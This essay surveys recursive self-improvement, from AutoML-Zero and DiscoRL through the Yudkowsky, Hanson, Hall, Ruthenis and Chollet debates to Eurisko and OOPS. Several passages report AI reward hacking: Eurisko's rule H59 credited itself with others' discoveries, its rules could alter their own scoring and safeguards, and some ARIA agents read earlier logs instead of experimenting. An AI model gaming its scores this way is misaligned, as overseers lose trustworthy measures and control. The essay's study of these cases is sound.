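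Real and colleagues generated that nonlinear data with a two-layer neural network and checked whether evolution could rediscover the network. When the search used a single task, the winning program had the network's numbers written into its code, like a sorting program that stores its two answers. With 100 tasks, each based on different numbers, hard-coding them no longer worked, and evolution found a program that learns them by backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards from an error to see how to adjust each layer.

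In a more open experiment, the algorithms had to tell apart pairs of categories of small photographs, and both Predict and Learn could use 58 operations. The experiment ran on 10,000 processes, each able to test thousands of programs a second. Runs usually lasted five days, which comes to roughly ten trillion programs or more. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm did better on new pairs of categories than a two-layer network designed by people. Real and colleagues then compared the best evolved algorithm with two standard methods, which they tuned with as much computing power as the evolved one had used in total.

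| Image collection (two categories at a time) | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The evolved algorithm contained several techniques that researchers already knew. It added noise to its input, multiplied input features together, rescaled each adjustment to a standard size, and made predictions with the sum of all its weights from throughout training, which amounts to averaging them. These improvements accumulated step by step from an empty program, and Real and colleagues credit the intermediate steps for evolution's advantage over random search. The larger sequence, from linear fitting to backpropagation to these refinements, reflects the order in which they set up the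 experiments, and no single search went through all of it.

The baselines were also old-fashioned for 2020. The programs could not express convolution, which image-recognition systems had relied on for years, so the search got only a little beyond a good two-layer network. The search also never changed its own procedure for copying, changing and discarding programs. Real and colleagues mention earlier attempts to find programs that improve themselves, and say they dropped this requirement.

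### A learning rule found by machine

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour using an update rule. People have designed these rules by hand for decades, usually basing them on particular predictions, such as how much reward will follow from an action. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, presented a way to learn the whole rule from data, but called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

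Oh et al. (2025), at Google DeepMind, scaled up this approach. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that starts out random, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. A large population of agents learns with the same rule, each in its own environment. The system estimates how well the agents perform, calculates which changes to the rule would have improved their performance, and makes those changes. The agents also output extra predictions with no predefined meaning, which the rule gradually comes to use.

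Oh and colleagues trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games and tested it on two other collections of games and 3D environments without further adjustment. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, including NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that the discovered rule beat or nearly matched the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. It also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it. Some of the rule's invented predictions anticipate large rewards, and others how uncertain the agent's choices will soon be.

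This is better evidence for machine discovery than AutoML-Zero, since the result competed with current methods and nobody had the rule beforehand. There is also a little feedback, because a better rule trains better agents, whose experience shapes the next adjustment to the rule. But people designed the procedure that adjusts the rule, and it stays the same throughout. The rule improved when Oh and colleagues supplied more varied environments and more experience, which doesn't show that one improvement made the next one easier. It is also hard to tell how much this particular procedure contributed. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

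### Language models with a historical cut-off

Training a language model only on old texts is a more literal way to re-run the history of an idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes rediscoveries of this kind as a general test of whether AI can produce transformative science.

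The few results so far are weak. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on text from before 1900. According to AI Productivity, a technology site, he removed any mention of Einstein or quantum mechanics, trained the model further on about 2,600 physics texts, and then gave it the observations that had led physicists to the new theories. Its output included some promising fragments, such as the conclusion that light must consist of separate pieces, but also explanations of particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. The training text for a sister model, *GPT-1905*, ends after Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but just before special relativity.

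Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and a cut-off at the end of 1930. They name later inventions, such as the helicopter and Turing's theoretical computer, as future tests. They did test programming, by showing models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples in Python, a modern programming language, and giving them 100 attempts at each new problem. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, the model turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly as the models got larger.

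We can't conclude much from these failures, because the models are poor at science in general. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on hard multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gets about 25%. Hla's GPT-1900 got 23.9%, the paper's own model 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while a small modern model got 51.6%. Old text is scarce, and much of it comes from scans full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional scans as from human transcriptions of the same texts.

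If such a model did produce a later discovery, the discovery might have come from a modern editor's footnote in its training data. Despite its filters, talkie has learned about the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

Recent models avoid the shortage of data, but they can be tested only on discoveries made in the months since their training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) compares how AI agents handle research problems from papers published before and after that date, and reports that they do worse on the later ones. This is suggestive at most, because the pool had only 30 papers, some cut-off dates were estimated, and the later papers may have been harder. *LLMs can't jump* (2026) offers a more principled reason for doubt. It distinguishes deduction and induction from abduction,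 the leap to a new hypothesis that explains a surprising result, and argues that language models lack abduction. On this account, Einstein made this leap by imagining himself in physical situations. If that is right, training a model on more old books would not supply the missing ability.

### Hints from people who know the answer

In nearly all these experiments, people who already knew the answer chose the building blocks, the tasks and the checker. With each choice, they may have ruled out wrong candidates and so done part of the search in advance.

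The rediscovery of backpropagation is the clearest case. Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network uses, and fixed the length of the programs to fit a known solution. The Learn part of the program that evolution found has eight instructions, each with a different operation. Choosing each instruction's operation from the 58 available in the later experiment, instead of from those eight, would allow about 7.6 million times as many combinations. Evolution doesn't try every combination, so the real saving was probably smaller, but it came from already knowing the solution.

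The objection is weaker against the open experiment, although Real and colleagues concede that some bias remained. Their programs handle one example at a time, for instance, which rules out techniques that work on batches. The objection is weakest where the search found something its designers didn't expect. When they used the search to adapt a working network to ten categories instead of two, 24 of 30 runs began to calculate the size of each adjustment from the network's own weights. None of the 30 comparison runs did this. Real and colleagues don't know why it helps, so they can hardly have built it in.

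When language models are tested on past discoveries, the question itself contains hints. If the physics of 1900 had contained 1,000 unexplained observations, pointing to the one that mattered would give about 10 bits of advice. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives models the earlier papers that a paper built on and asks them to predict its central insight. This tests whether a model can combine the right sources once someone has picked them out. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) restates famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary, so that a model can't just recite the answer, but whoever writes the puzzle still knows what to ask. Under the Einstein Test, the system could request experiments, and the testers would supply results only for those that were possible at the time, so the system would have to work out for itself what was worth measuring.

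Another way to avoid the problem is to use simulated worlds with invented laws of nature. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, places AI agents in such worlds, where they have to discover the hidden rules by experiment. No existing text, old or modern, contains these rules. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of experimenting.

A system searching for a better version of itself would not get this help. Its designers can supply a checker, but they can't cut the list of operations down to the eight the answer needs, because nobody has found the answer yet.

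## Human beings: general problem solvers with a fixed brain

People made their discoveries without that kind of help. Nobody told the first farmers or physicists which ideas to combine, yet people went from stone tools to computers in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce the human brain. No other known problem solver keeps extending the range of problems it can solve like this. People changed what they knew, what tools they used and how they worked together, while their brains stayed much the same. How much we can learn from human history about a self-rewriting machine depends on how much that fixed brain matters.

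### A brain that runs in the background

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on a shared blog. Yudkowsky sets out his side in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which treats evolution and human thought as two kinds of optimisation process that find designs a random search would almost never hit. Randomly rearranging the parts of a car, for example, would probably produce something that couldn't even roll.

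Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, which is what a process produces, from the meta level, which is the process itself. In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level, while mutation, recombination and selection are on the meta level. Each new adaptation opens the way to others, but a well-adapted cat doesn't make natural selection work better. Cells, DNA and sexual reproduction are among the few exceptions. They changed how evolution searches, and biologists organise the history of life around them. He thinks a clever programmer would come up with ideas like these in the first ten minutes of designing such a system. These changes made so much difference because natural selection began by accident and was extremely inefficient.

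On his account, human history has the same structure. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. He compares the brain to a protected interpreter, a program that runs other programs but that those programs can't change. Writing and scientific method do affect the brain, because they teach people how to think, but the effect is shallow. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewrite his own brain to follow it. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little, which suggests that the brain contributes much more to science than the instruction does.

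One reader objected that brains change, since they grow new cells and rewire themselves as people learn. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the rules by which the brain adapts, which stay constant while its connections change.

An AI that could rewrite its own code down to the lowest level would still have fixed parts, such as its processor and the laws of physics. But no fixed part would do the optimising, so the AI could improve all of its search methods. Suppose a researcher's brain works at a constant rate and she makes one improvement a year, or ten in ten years. If each improvement also made her brain 10% faster, the tenth would arrive in less than seven years, and the intervals would keep shrinking. If each improvement also took 10% more work than the last, each would still take a year.

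This is why Yudkowsky refuses to extend graphs of past economic growth beyond the arrival of such an AI. Those graphs plot results against time, which makes sense while the optimising power behind them stays roughly constant. He would plot them against optimising power instead. He adds that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from access to its own brain. He admits that his analogies support qualitative predictions at best.

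People could in principle rewrite the brain too, by editing the genes that build it. Yudkowsky expected slow progress from this, because nobody understands well how genes affect brains and each cycle would take about 18 years, the time children need to grow up. He still thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would change society enormously.

### Earlier accelerations

Hanson replied that we can describe any new development as either unprecedented or familiar, depending on which features we emphasise. In his view, earlier changes such as farming and industry had also improved the process of improvement, and the accelerations that followed them were the best available guide to the next one. The important question was how closely an AI that changes its own architecture resembles those cases.

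Readers of the blog gave further examples. Engineers have used computers for decades to design the next generation of computers. The brain has also had some influence on its own design, since people choose their partners partly for their minds. One reader thought it misleading to consider the brain alone, because people have shaped their brains with culture and extended them with machines.

Yudkowsky answered that one can't dismiss the new feedback loop by using a description too coarse to show it. Extrapolating from human history to a self-rewriting AI would be like extrapolating a bird's flight to a height where there is no air.

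The bird example works because we know that wings need air. We have no comparable knowledge of what happens when a mind rewrites the part of itself that searches, so the comparison restates Yudkowsky's position without supporting it. The history both men appeal to is also ambiguous. Writing and science sped up progress without changing the brain, so acceleration doesn't require rewriting it, which favours Hanson. But if these shallow changes to human thinking had such large effects, a deeper change might have larger ones, and we have no past case of a deeper change to measure.

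### Whether learning has a ceiling

Both men assume that much improvement is still possible. Hall asked whether a learner can improve without limit, and collected arguments on each side.

One argument against runaway self-improvement comes from animals. Many species learn, and cats even house-train their kittens, but every species has a clear limit to its abilities. Chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. People are animals too. They learn rapidly in childhood, in fairly fixed phases, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. No human being has ever undergone runaway self-improvement, so anyone who thinks a mind could do so has to explain how.

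Another argument concerns bias, the order in which a learner tries candidates. Bias can make a universal search enormously faster or slower, depending on how well it suits the problem. Hall argues that fast learners need a strong bias, which makes them narrow and likely to get stuck, while learners with a weak bias can't handle sizable problems. If so, every useful learner has limited generality. Half a century of AI programs that stalled, including Eurisko, seemed to support this.

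Evolution may be a counterexample. Every new structure gives it more possibilities to search through, so by this reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that something keeps narrowing the search as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it. But estimates of the computation needed to re-run evolution suggest that evolution also had an immense amount available.

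Hall also thinks only a difference in kind, such as an unlimited ability to learn, can explain why humans have fared so differently from their closest relatives. He estimates that there are about 100,000 chimpanzees, a number human births could match in about eight hours, although the two species had a common ancestor only some 5 million years ago. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of the arrival of modern humans in Europe.

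A small difference might be enough, though. If one species passes on slightly more of what it learns than it forgets, its knowledge accumulates, and after enough generations it will be far ahead. Modern humans also lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built cities, so the brain alone did not produce the results Hall wants to explain.

He finds the scientific community the most compelling case. Individual scientists learn slowly and die, but the community keeps what they found and has no apparent limit on what it can learn. It has repeatedly replaced its basic assumptions and arrived at concepts, such as the universal computer, that have nothing to do with the environment in which people evolved. The community also provides a reply to the argument from bias, because even if one scientist never overcomes the wrong bias, another may have a bias that suits the problem.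 For example, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift when most geologists were sure they stayed put.

Hall argues that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a machine that emulates the whole scientific community. Human-level AI would therefore be enough for unlimited improvement, even if the average individual falls just short of being capable of it. The arguments against unlimited improvement generalise from single brains and from programs that were too weak, whereas science is an example of a system that has kept improving.

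Science has kept progressing for a few centuries, but this doesn't show that its progress has no limit. More importantly for self-rewriting, scientists made this progress with fixed brains. It is good evidence that a group of problem solvers can keep extending the range of problems it can solve, and much poorer evidence that better solvers make the next improvement come sooner. Hall cites an exponential trend in science and technology, but the number of scientists and the quality of their instruments grew over the same period.

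### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that individual people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. In his view, an AI that could create explanations would also be a universal explainer, so it would not differ in kind from a person. It might have more speed and memory, but people can add to their own with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. Hall comes close to this view and finds it heartening, because it means that people could in theory learn whatever the machines discover.

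Critics reply that a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind. A computer is strictly universal only if it has unlimited memory, and human memory is limited. If an idea has too many parts for anyone to hold in mind at once, people may be unable to grasp it, however patient they are.

Paper helps with calculation more obviously than with understanding. With enough of it, someone could compute a vast number by following rules step by step and have no idea what the number meant. A five-year-old could likewise learn to manipulate the symbols of formal logic without understanding them. Deutsch's claim requires that people understand the result, and it is less clear that a notebook can extend that ability without limit.

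Even if Deutsch is right, his view doesn't settle how fast anyone finds explanations, and self-rewriting was only supposed to improve speed and memory. If an AI took a week to find a theory that would have taken people a century to find, people might well understand it after some years of study, but by then the AI could have used it to build its successor. Being able to understand the theory in principle would be little help to someone trying to supervise the process.

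### A threshold for general intelligence

Hall left open where unlimited learning begins. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. Ruthenis models this claim on computational universality, which a machine also either has or lacks.

Ruthenis thinks people's general ability consists of building new abstractions and reasoning with them. A chess player, for example, learns to see a long series of moves as a single strategy. Strategies follow different rules from moves, and the player can learn those rules and combine strategies into something larger. Since people can apparently do this with any mathematical object, no environment is beyond them in principle. Ruthenis thinks they haven't undergone runaway self-improvement because this ability lacks "write-access" to some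 parts of the mind, such as the instincts. This is close to Yudkowsky's protected interpreter, except that Ruthenis places the barrier between parts of the same mind.

Language models as they were in 2023 contrast with human beings. If a model is told that the made-up variable "vulpnftj" equals −1 and is asked to add 3 to it, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that name before. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a ready-made routine for variables, with an empty slot for the name. Enough such routines, stacked from simple arithmetic up to whole fields of study, could cover nearly everything people have written about, but only training could add new ones.

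A system past the threshold could make its own routines and use them to make others, so its abilities would grow through its own thinking. Ruthenis places the start of recursive self-improvement at this threshold, and compares it to a person practising a skill or a civilisation developing its industry. A new general system might be weak at first and look like a very capable system that isn't general. Engineers would then develop their tests and safeguards on the ready-made routines, but those routines would stop mattering once the general part took over.

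The commenter cfoster0 drew a different conclusion from the comparison with computers. The bar for computational universality is extremely low, since a machine with a single type of instruction can clear it, and there are no further bars above it. If intelligence is similar, the neural networks of 1995 may already have cleared the bar, in which case nothing dramatic is still to come. Asked what the world would look like without a threshold, Ruthenis answered that animals would do useful things that people could not understand. For example, an octopus would benefit from some sequence of movements, and nobody would be able to work out why. The absence of such observations is weak evidence for a threshold, because people might also fail to notice patterns for which they have no concepts.

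Another commenter accepted that universality might be all-or-nothing but expected the abilities behind it to improve smoothly. Feedback loops already exist before any threshold, since better AI helps human researchers build even better AI. A system that builds on its own abstractions would add another loop, but it isn't clear why that loop should be much stronger than the existing ones.

Ruthenis replied that existing data may already contain the answers to many open problems, so a system that could think them through would not have to wait for experiments. Ruthenis gave the example of protein folding, where AI programs outperform the best handwritten methods. This shows that people had missed useful information in their data. But laboratories had spent decades collecting that data, and the programs that used it were narrow and below the supposed threshold. The example therefore fits the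 commenter's view at least as well.

The commenter also proposed a test similar to the experiments with historical cut-offs. Engineers could remove a field such as complexity theory from the training data and see whether the AI reinvents it from the problems that led to it. Ruthenis doubted that any version of this would work. If the missing step is small, a system might supply it by combining ideas it already has. If it is large, most people would fail too, even though they count as generally intelligent. There might be a suitable size in between, but Ruthenis didn't know how to find it. Without a workable test, the threshold is hard to refute or to use as a warning.

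In 2023 Ruthenis could still cite the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models, but that evidence has weakened because AI systems have now produced mathematical results that people had failed to find. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis describes these results as laborious constructions from known pieces by known methods, including the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and had a million-dollar prize attached. Ruthenis also raises the possibility that conceptually new discoveries are only ordinary ones on a large enough scale. If so, more training could produce them without the system crossing a threshold. Much published human mathematics also combines known methods, so this standard doesn't clearly distinguish AI systems from humans.

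### Civilisation as the improver

François Chollet, who created the neural network software library Keras, argues in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so a single mind is the wrong thing to look at. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of perhaps 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thinks civilisation as a whole may eventually build an AI cleverer than any one person, but that this AI, like a single person, could not build a better one by itself.

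On this view, the loop of self-improvement has been running for a long time with unspectacular results. Chollet claims that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He says that whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. His main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo. Humans had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and surpassed all of that knowledge after playing against itself for three days. So a single system can sometimes overtake what a civilisation has accumulated,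 and Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different.

A fairly good explanation is that the rules of Go provide a perfect check that takes almost no computation, and a computer can play a vast number of games in three days. An AI that tries to design a better AI has no exact test for "better" and has to wait while each candidate trains. Yudkowsky answers points of this kind by saying that needing some experience isn't the same as needing a lot. That is true, but it leaves open how much experience is needed.

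He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. The crowd had thousands of times as much brain tissue, but people share thoughts slowly, through speech and writing. They also have to teach each new generation from the beginning, whereas a machine could copy what it knows. The game is good evidence that human groups waste much of their combined ability. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so it doesn't show that he could have reached his level without civilisation.

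Chollet says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but still had to wait for their computers, progress might be 50 times as fast, which would fit a decade of research into about ten weeks. He thinks processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's researchers by a factor of five at most.

In a simple model where research alternates between thinking and waiting, the first guess, a factor of 50, is possible only if waiting takes up no more than about 2% of the time. A full factor of five from faster processors would mean that waiting for computers takes up about 80% of the time. Both guesses can be right only if faster thinkers change how they work, and Yudkowsky expects them to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. How far they could do this without learning less is an empirical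 question. Still, his basic point holds with much more cautious figures, because any speed-up would mean that brains had been slowing research down.

They also disagree about what history shows. Chollet says that self-improving systems never achieve exponential progress in practice, and Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has. He says it kept growing because people find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, but blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect inside a single unified AI. Neither measure is much use here. The economy grows partly because there are more people and machines, so its size doesn't measure how good civilisation has become at solving problems. And Chollet compares two half-centuries of physics without a unit for measuring progress.

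Chollet's best point, that a lone mind achieves little, may not apply to the systems MIRI worries about. Yudkowsky says it hardly matters whether we think of an AI as one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently. Thousands of copies that share their notes, tools and results would be a small civilisation, much like Hall's community of machines. They would still need computers to run their experiments, but would not need to wait for people to read the results.

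## Eurisko and OOPS: early programs that changed their own search

A program can change its own search method, whereas the human brain has stayed fixed. It can store the rules that guide its search in memory, alongside the things it is searching for, and edit both. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had the idea for such a program, Eurisko, in 1976. About 25 years later, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed OOPS, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which can change much less about itself but comes with a guarantee.

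### Why rules were harder to edit than mathematics

Lenat built Eurisko to overcome the limits of AM, his earlier program for discovering mathematical concepts. AM used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next and judging how interesting the results were. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM made superintelligent machines seem imminent, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat and Brown write in their 1983 conference paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, that AM opened up new fields but couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for exploring them. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as another field.

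This turned out to be much harder than it looked. In *EURISKO*, his account of the project, Lenat explains why by re-examining AM's early success. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of the concept. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checks that an object is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places gave AM a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept. Many useful mathematical ideas are only a line or two long in Lisp, so a small change to one often produced another. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, fewer of its changes produced useful concepts.

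Lenat got worse results from the start when he applied AM's editing operations to heuristics. Nearly all the edited heuristics were useless, and many did harm. Each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, and either could take up more than a page of code. Universal search has the same difficulty, because blind changes reach a useful program quickly only if that program is short in the language it is written in.

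So Lenat changed the language by splitting conditions and actions into dozens of small labelled slots, each for one kind of test or step. For example, many rules ended by printing something, so he gave final printing its own slot. Over six years the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to three, and the old editing operations began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko eventually invented slots too, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but people did much of the restructuring. Lenat considers a suitable language even more necessary than new heuristics.

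### Rules that act on rules

Eurisko stores everything as a "unit", a record with named slots. The unit for a heuristic contains its conditions and actions, a score for its worth, and notes on who or what created it and how it has performed. Mathematical operations and spaceship guns are stored in the same way. A heuristic that examines and modifies units can therefore work on other heuristics without special code.

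In an example Lenat gives, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with a good record. Eurisko used a third to generalise H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in its preliminary test, which checks quickly whether the rule might be relevant. The new version passed its test much more often than H12 but was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, and another prohibited generalising any preliminary test. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and kept records. The first rule and a variant of the second survived permanently.

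This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the surviving rules made Eurisko better at editing rules. But trying out a new rule took about ten times as much effort as trying out an ordinary concept, since the rule might have to produce and test a dozen concepts before anyone could tell whether it was any good.

Eurisko was less successful at improving its own code. Lenat had also used units to represent the loop that chooses topics, tasks and rules, so that the program could improve it, but he reports that the program's changes to the loop "always resulted in bugs". In another experiment, Eurisko found that a fast equality test could sometimes replace a slower one, and it swapped them in parts of its own code. A few of the changes helped, but most introduced errors.

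### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, such as weapons, armour and damage, along with a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko made variants of the fleet and simulated battles between them. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser and tried to turn the differences into design rules, which then guided the next variants.

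After 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. One was tiny, unarmoured and so agile that normal weapons could not hit it. The idea for this ship came from a simulation in which a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise terrible fleet. Nearly all the other players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five, but four exchanges later the opponent had none left. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody on Lenat's side had ever played the game or seen it played. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet of mainly fast, unarmoured ships.

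Lenat admits that Eurisko discovered loopholes in the game and very little about naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Eurisko's lack of common sense helped here, because common sense would have steered it towards realistic designs.

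Eurisko also had help from Lenat. Every morning, after an overnight run, he deleted heuristics that he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the victory about 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and added that neither could have won without the other. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, while he caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of its time. The 60/40 split is his impression, and testing it would have required running Eurisko without his intervention.

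The second tournament is better evidence that the learned rules helped with later searches. Eurisko had learned from the first year's battles the heuristic that the best design is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. Under the tournament's new rules, this heuristic quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that played a key part in the winning fleet. Learned rules also helped in a simulation of biological evolution, where changes that had worked well together, such as thicker fur and more fat, became more likely to occur together again. Lenat says the simulated animals improved rapidly with such rules and hardly at all with random mutation.

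### A rule that took the credit

Eurisko scored its units from 0 to 1,000 by how useful they had been, and used the scores to allocate its time. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see what was so good about the rule. They eventually found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

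This was difficult to prevent in general. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard Lenat wrote. He finally set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. Eurisko also produced another rule, that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and it should eliminate them. Luckily, this rule was one of the first it eliminated.

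Eurisko's scores rewarded something other than what Lenat wanted, as did the checker that passes a sorting program even though it also deletes a file. Eurisko's heuristics could also edit the records used to score them. Protecting those records prevents such edits, but it doesn't make the scores a good measure of a heuristic's worth. In practice, Lenat's own judgement, which he applied every morning, was part of the measure.

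It is hard to tell whether Eurisko's progress ever sped up. In mathematics, about 500 hours of running produced 200 interesting concepts, 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful types of slot, but these totals don't show whether the eleventh heuristic took less work than the first. None of the heuristics was a powerful new one specific to set theory or number theory, perhaps because so many mathematicians had already explored those fields.

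### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Sceptics coined the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could go on learning and improving itself indefinitely. Hall says they cite AM and Eurisko more often than any other programs, which he finds ironic because these two came closest to the kind of learning everyone wanted. He accepts that many systems stopped improving, but thinks the interesting question is whether every possible system would.

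Lenat's explanation supports a narrower conclusion than the label suggests. On his account, a program stalls when its edits no longer suit the language in which it stores its ideas, and a better language can get it moving again. AM fits the first claim and Eurisko the second, at least as Lenat saw it in 1983, when he was still reporting growing success. But he acknowledges that he drew these lessons from the same experiences he uses them to explain.

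Researchers disagreed about how much anyone had learned from the failure. Haase thought it unusual that Lenat went back to explain AM's problems at all, since most AI projects got brief attention and were then forgotten. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. His complaint seems fair for Eurisko too. Researchers would have learned more about what caused its results by running it without Lenat, or without the learned heuristics, than by entering it in another tournament.

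### How OOPS stores and reuses solutions

Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes Lenat's system as a "human-assisted self-improver" and looks for a method that needs no human help. OOPS is a version of universal search that stores its earlier solutions. It receives a series of tasks, each with a checker, and handles each new task as follows.

1. It sets a small time limit.
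2. It spends half of this time on programs that begin with its most recent successful program and continue from there. It tests these only on the new task.
3. It spends the other half on programs that start afresh, although they may call stored programs or copy and edit them. If the aim is one program for the whole series, it tests these on every task so far.
4. If neither half succeeds, it doubles the limit and tries again.
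5. When a program succeeds, OOPS stores it permanently in memory that no later program can change.

The second step can skip the earlier tasks because instructions added to the end of the stored program will never run on them. OOPS runs a program while still writing it, and adds an instruction only when the program reaches the end of its code and needs another. The stored program solved the earlier tasks without needing any more instructions.

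Running unfinished programs also lets the beginning of a program influence the search for the rest. Each instruction has a probability of coming next, and the code so far can change these probabilities. The first few instructions might, for example, make everything used in an earlier solution more likely, and so act as a small search method for the rest of the program. When a beginning has used up its share of the time, OOPS undoes all its effects, including the changed probabilities, and tries another.

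OOPS is guaranteed to take at most eight times as long as an ideal universal search, ignoring some hardware overhead. Splitting its time between old and fresh programs, doubling the time limit, and undoing the effects of failed programs each slow it by a factor of two. Storing a solution never makes any other program less likely, so useless experience does little damage. In an earlier system of Schmidhuber's, each success raised the probability of the successful program and lowered that of the others, which could slow later searches.

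But the guarantee is relative to the initial probabilities. If they make the solution extremely unlikely, a search within a factor of eight of the ideal will still take far too long to find it.

### Sixty tasks in four days

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on a personal computer, using a programming language with 73 instructions. In each of the first 30 tasks, the program received a number n and had to write n ones followed by n twos. The k-th task required a single program that worked for every n up to k.

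The other 30 tasks were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 30 disks need more than a billion. A short recursive program, one that calls itself on a smaller version of the problem, solves the puzzle for any number of disks. It moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it.

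| Tasks solved | Time since the start |
|---|---|
| Ones and twos, n = 1 | Less than a second |
| n up to 2 | 10 seconds |
| n up to 3 | 1 minute |
| n up to 4 | Less than an hour |
| n up to 5 | A few minutes later |
| n up to 6, with a program that works for any n | 0.3 days |
| n up to 30 | 20 milliseconds later |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | Less than a millisecond later |
| Up to 2 disks | More than a day |
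| Up to 3 disks, with a program that works for any number | About 3 days |
| Up to 30 disks | About 4 days |

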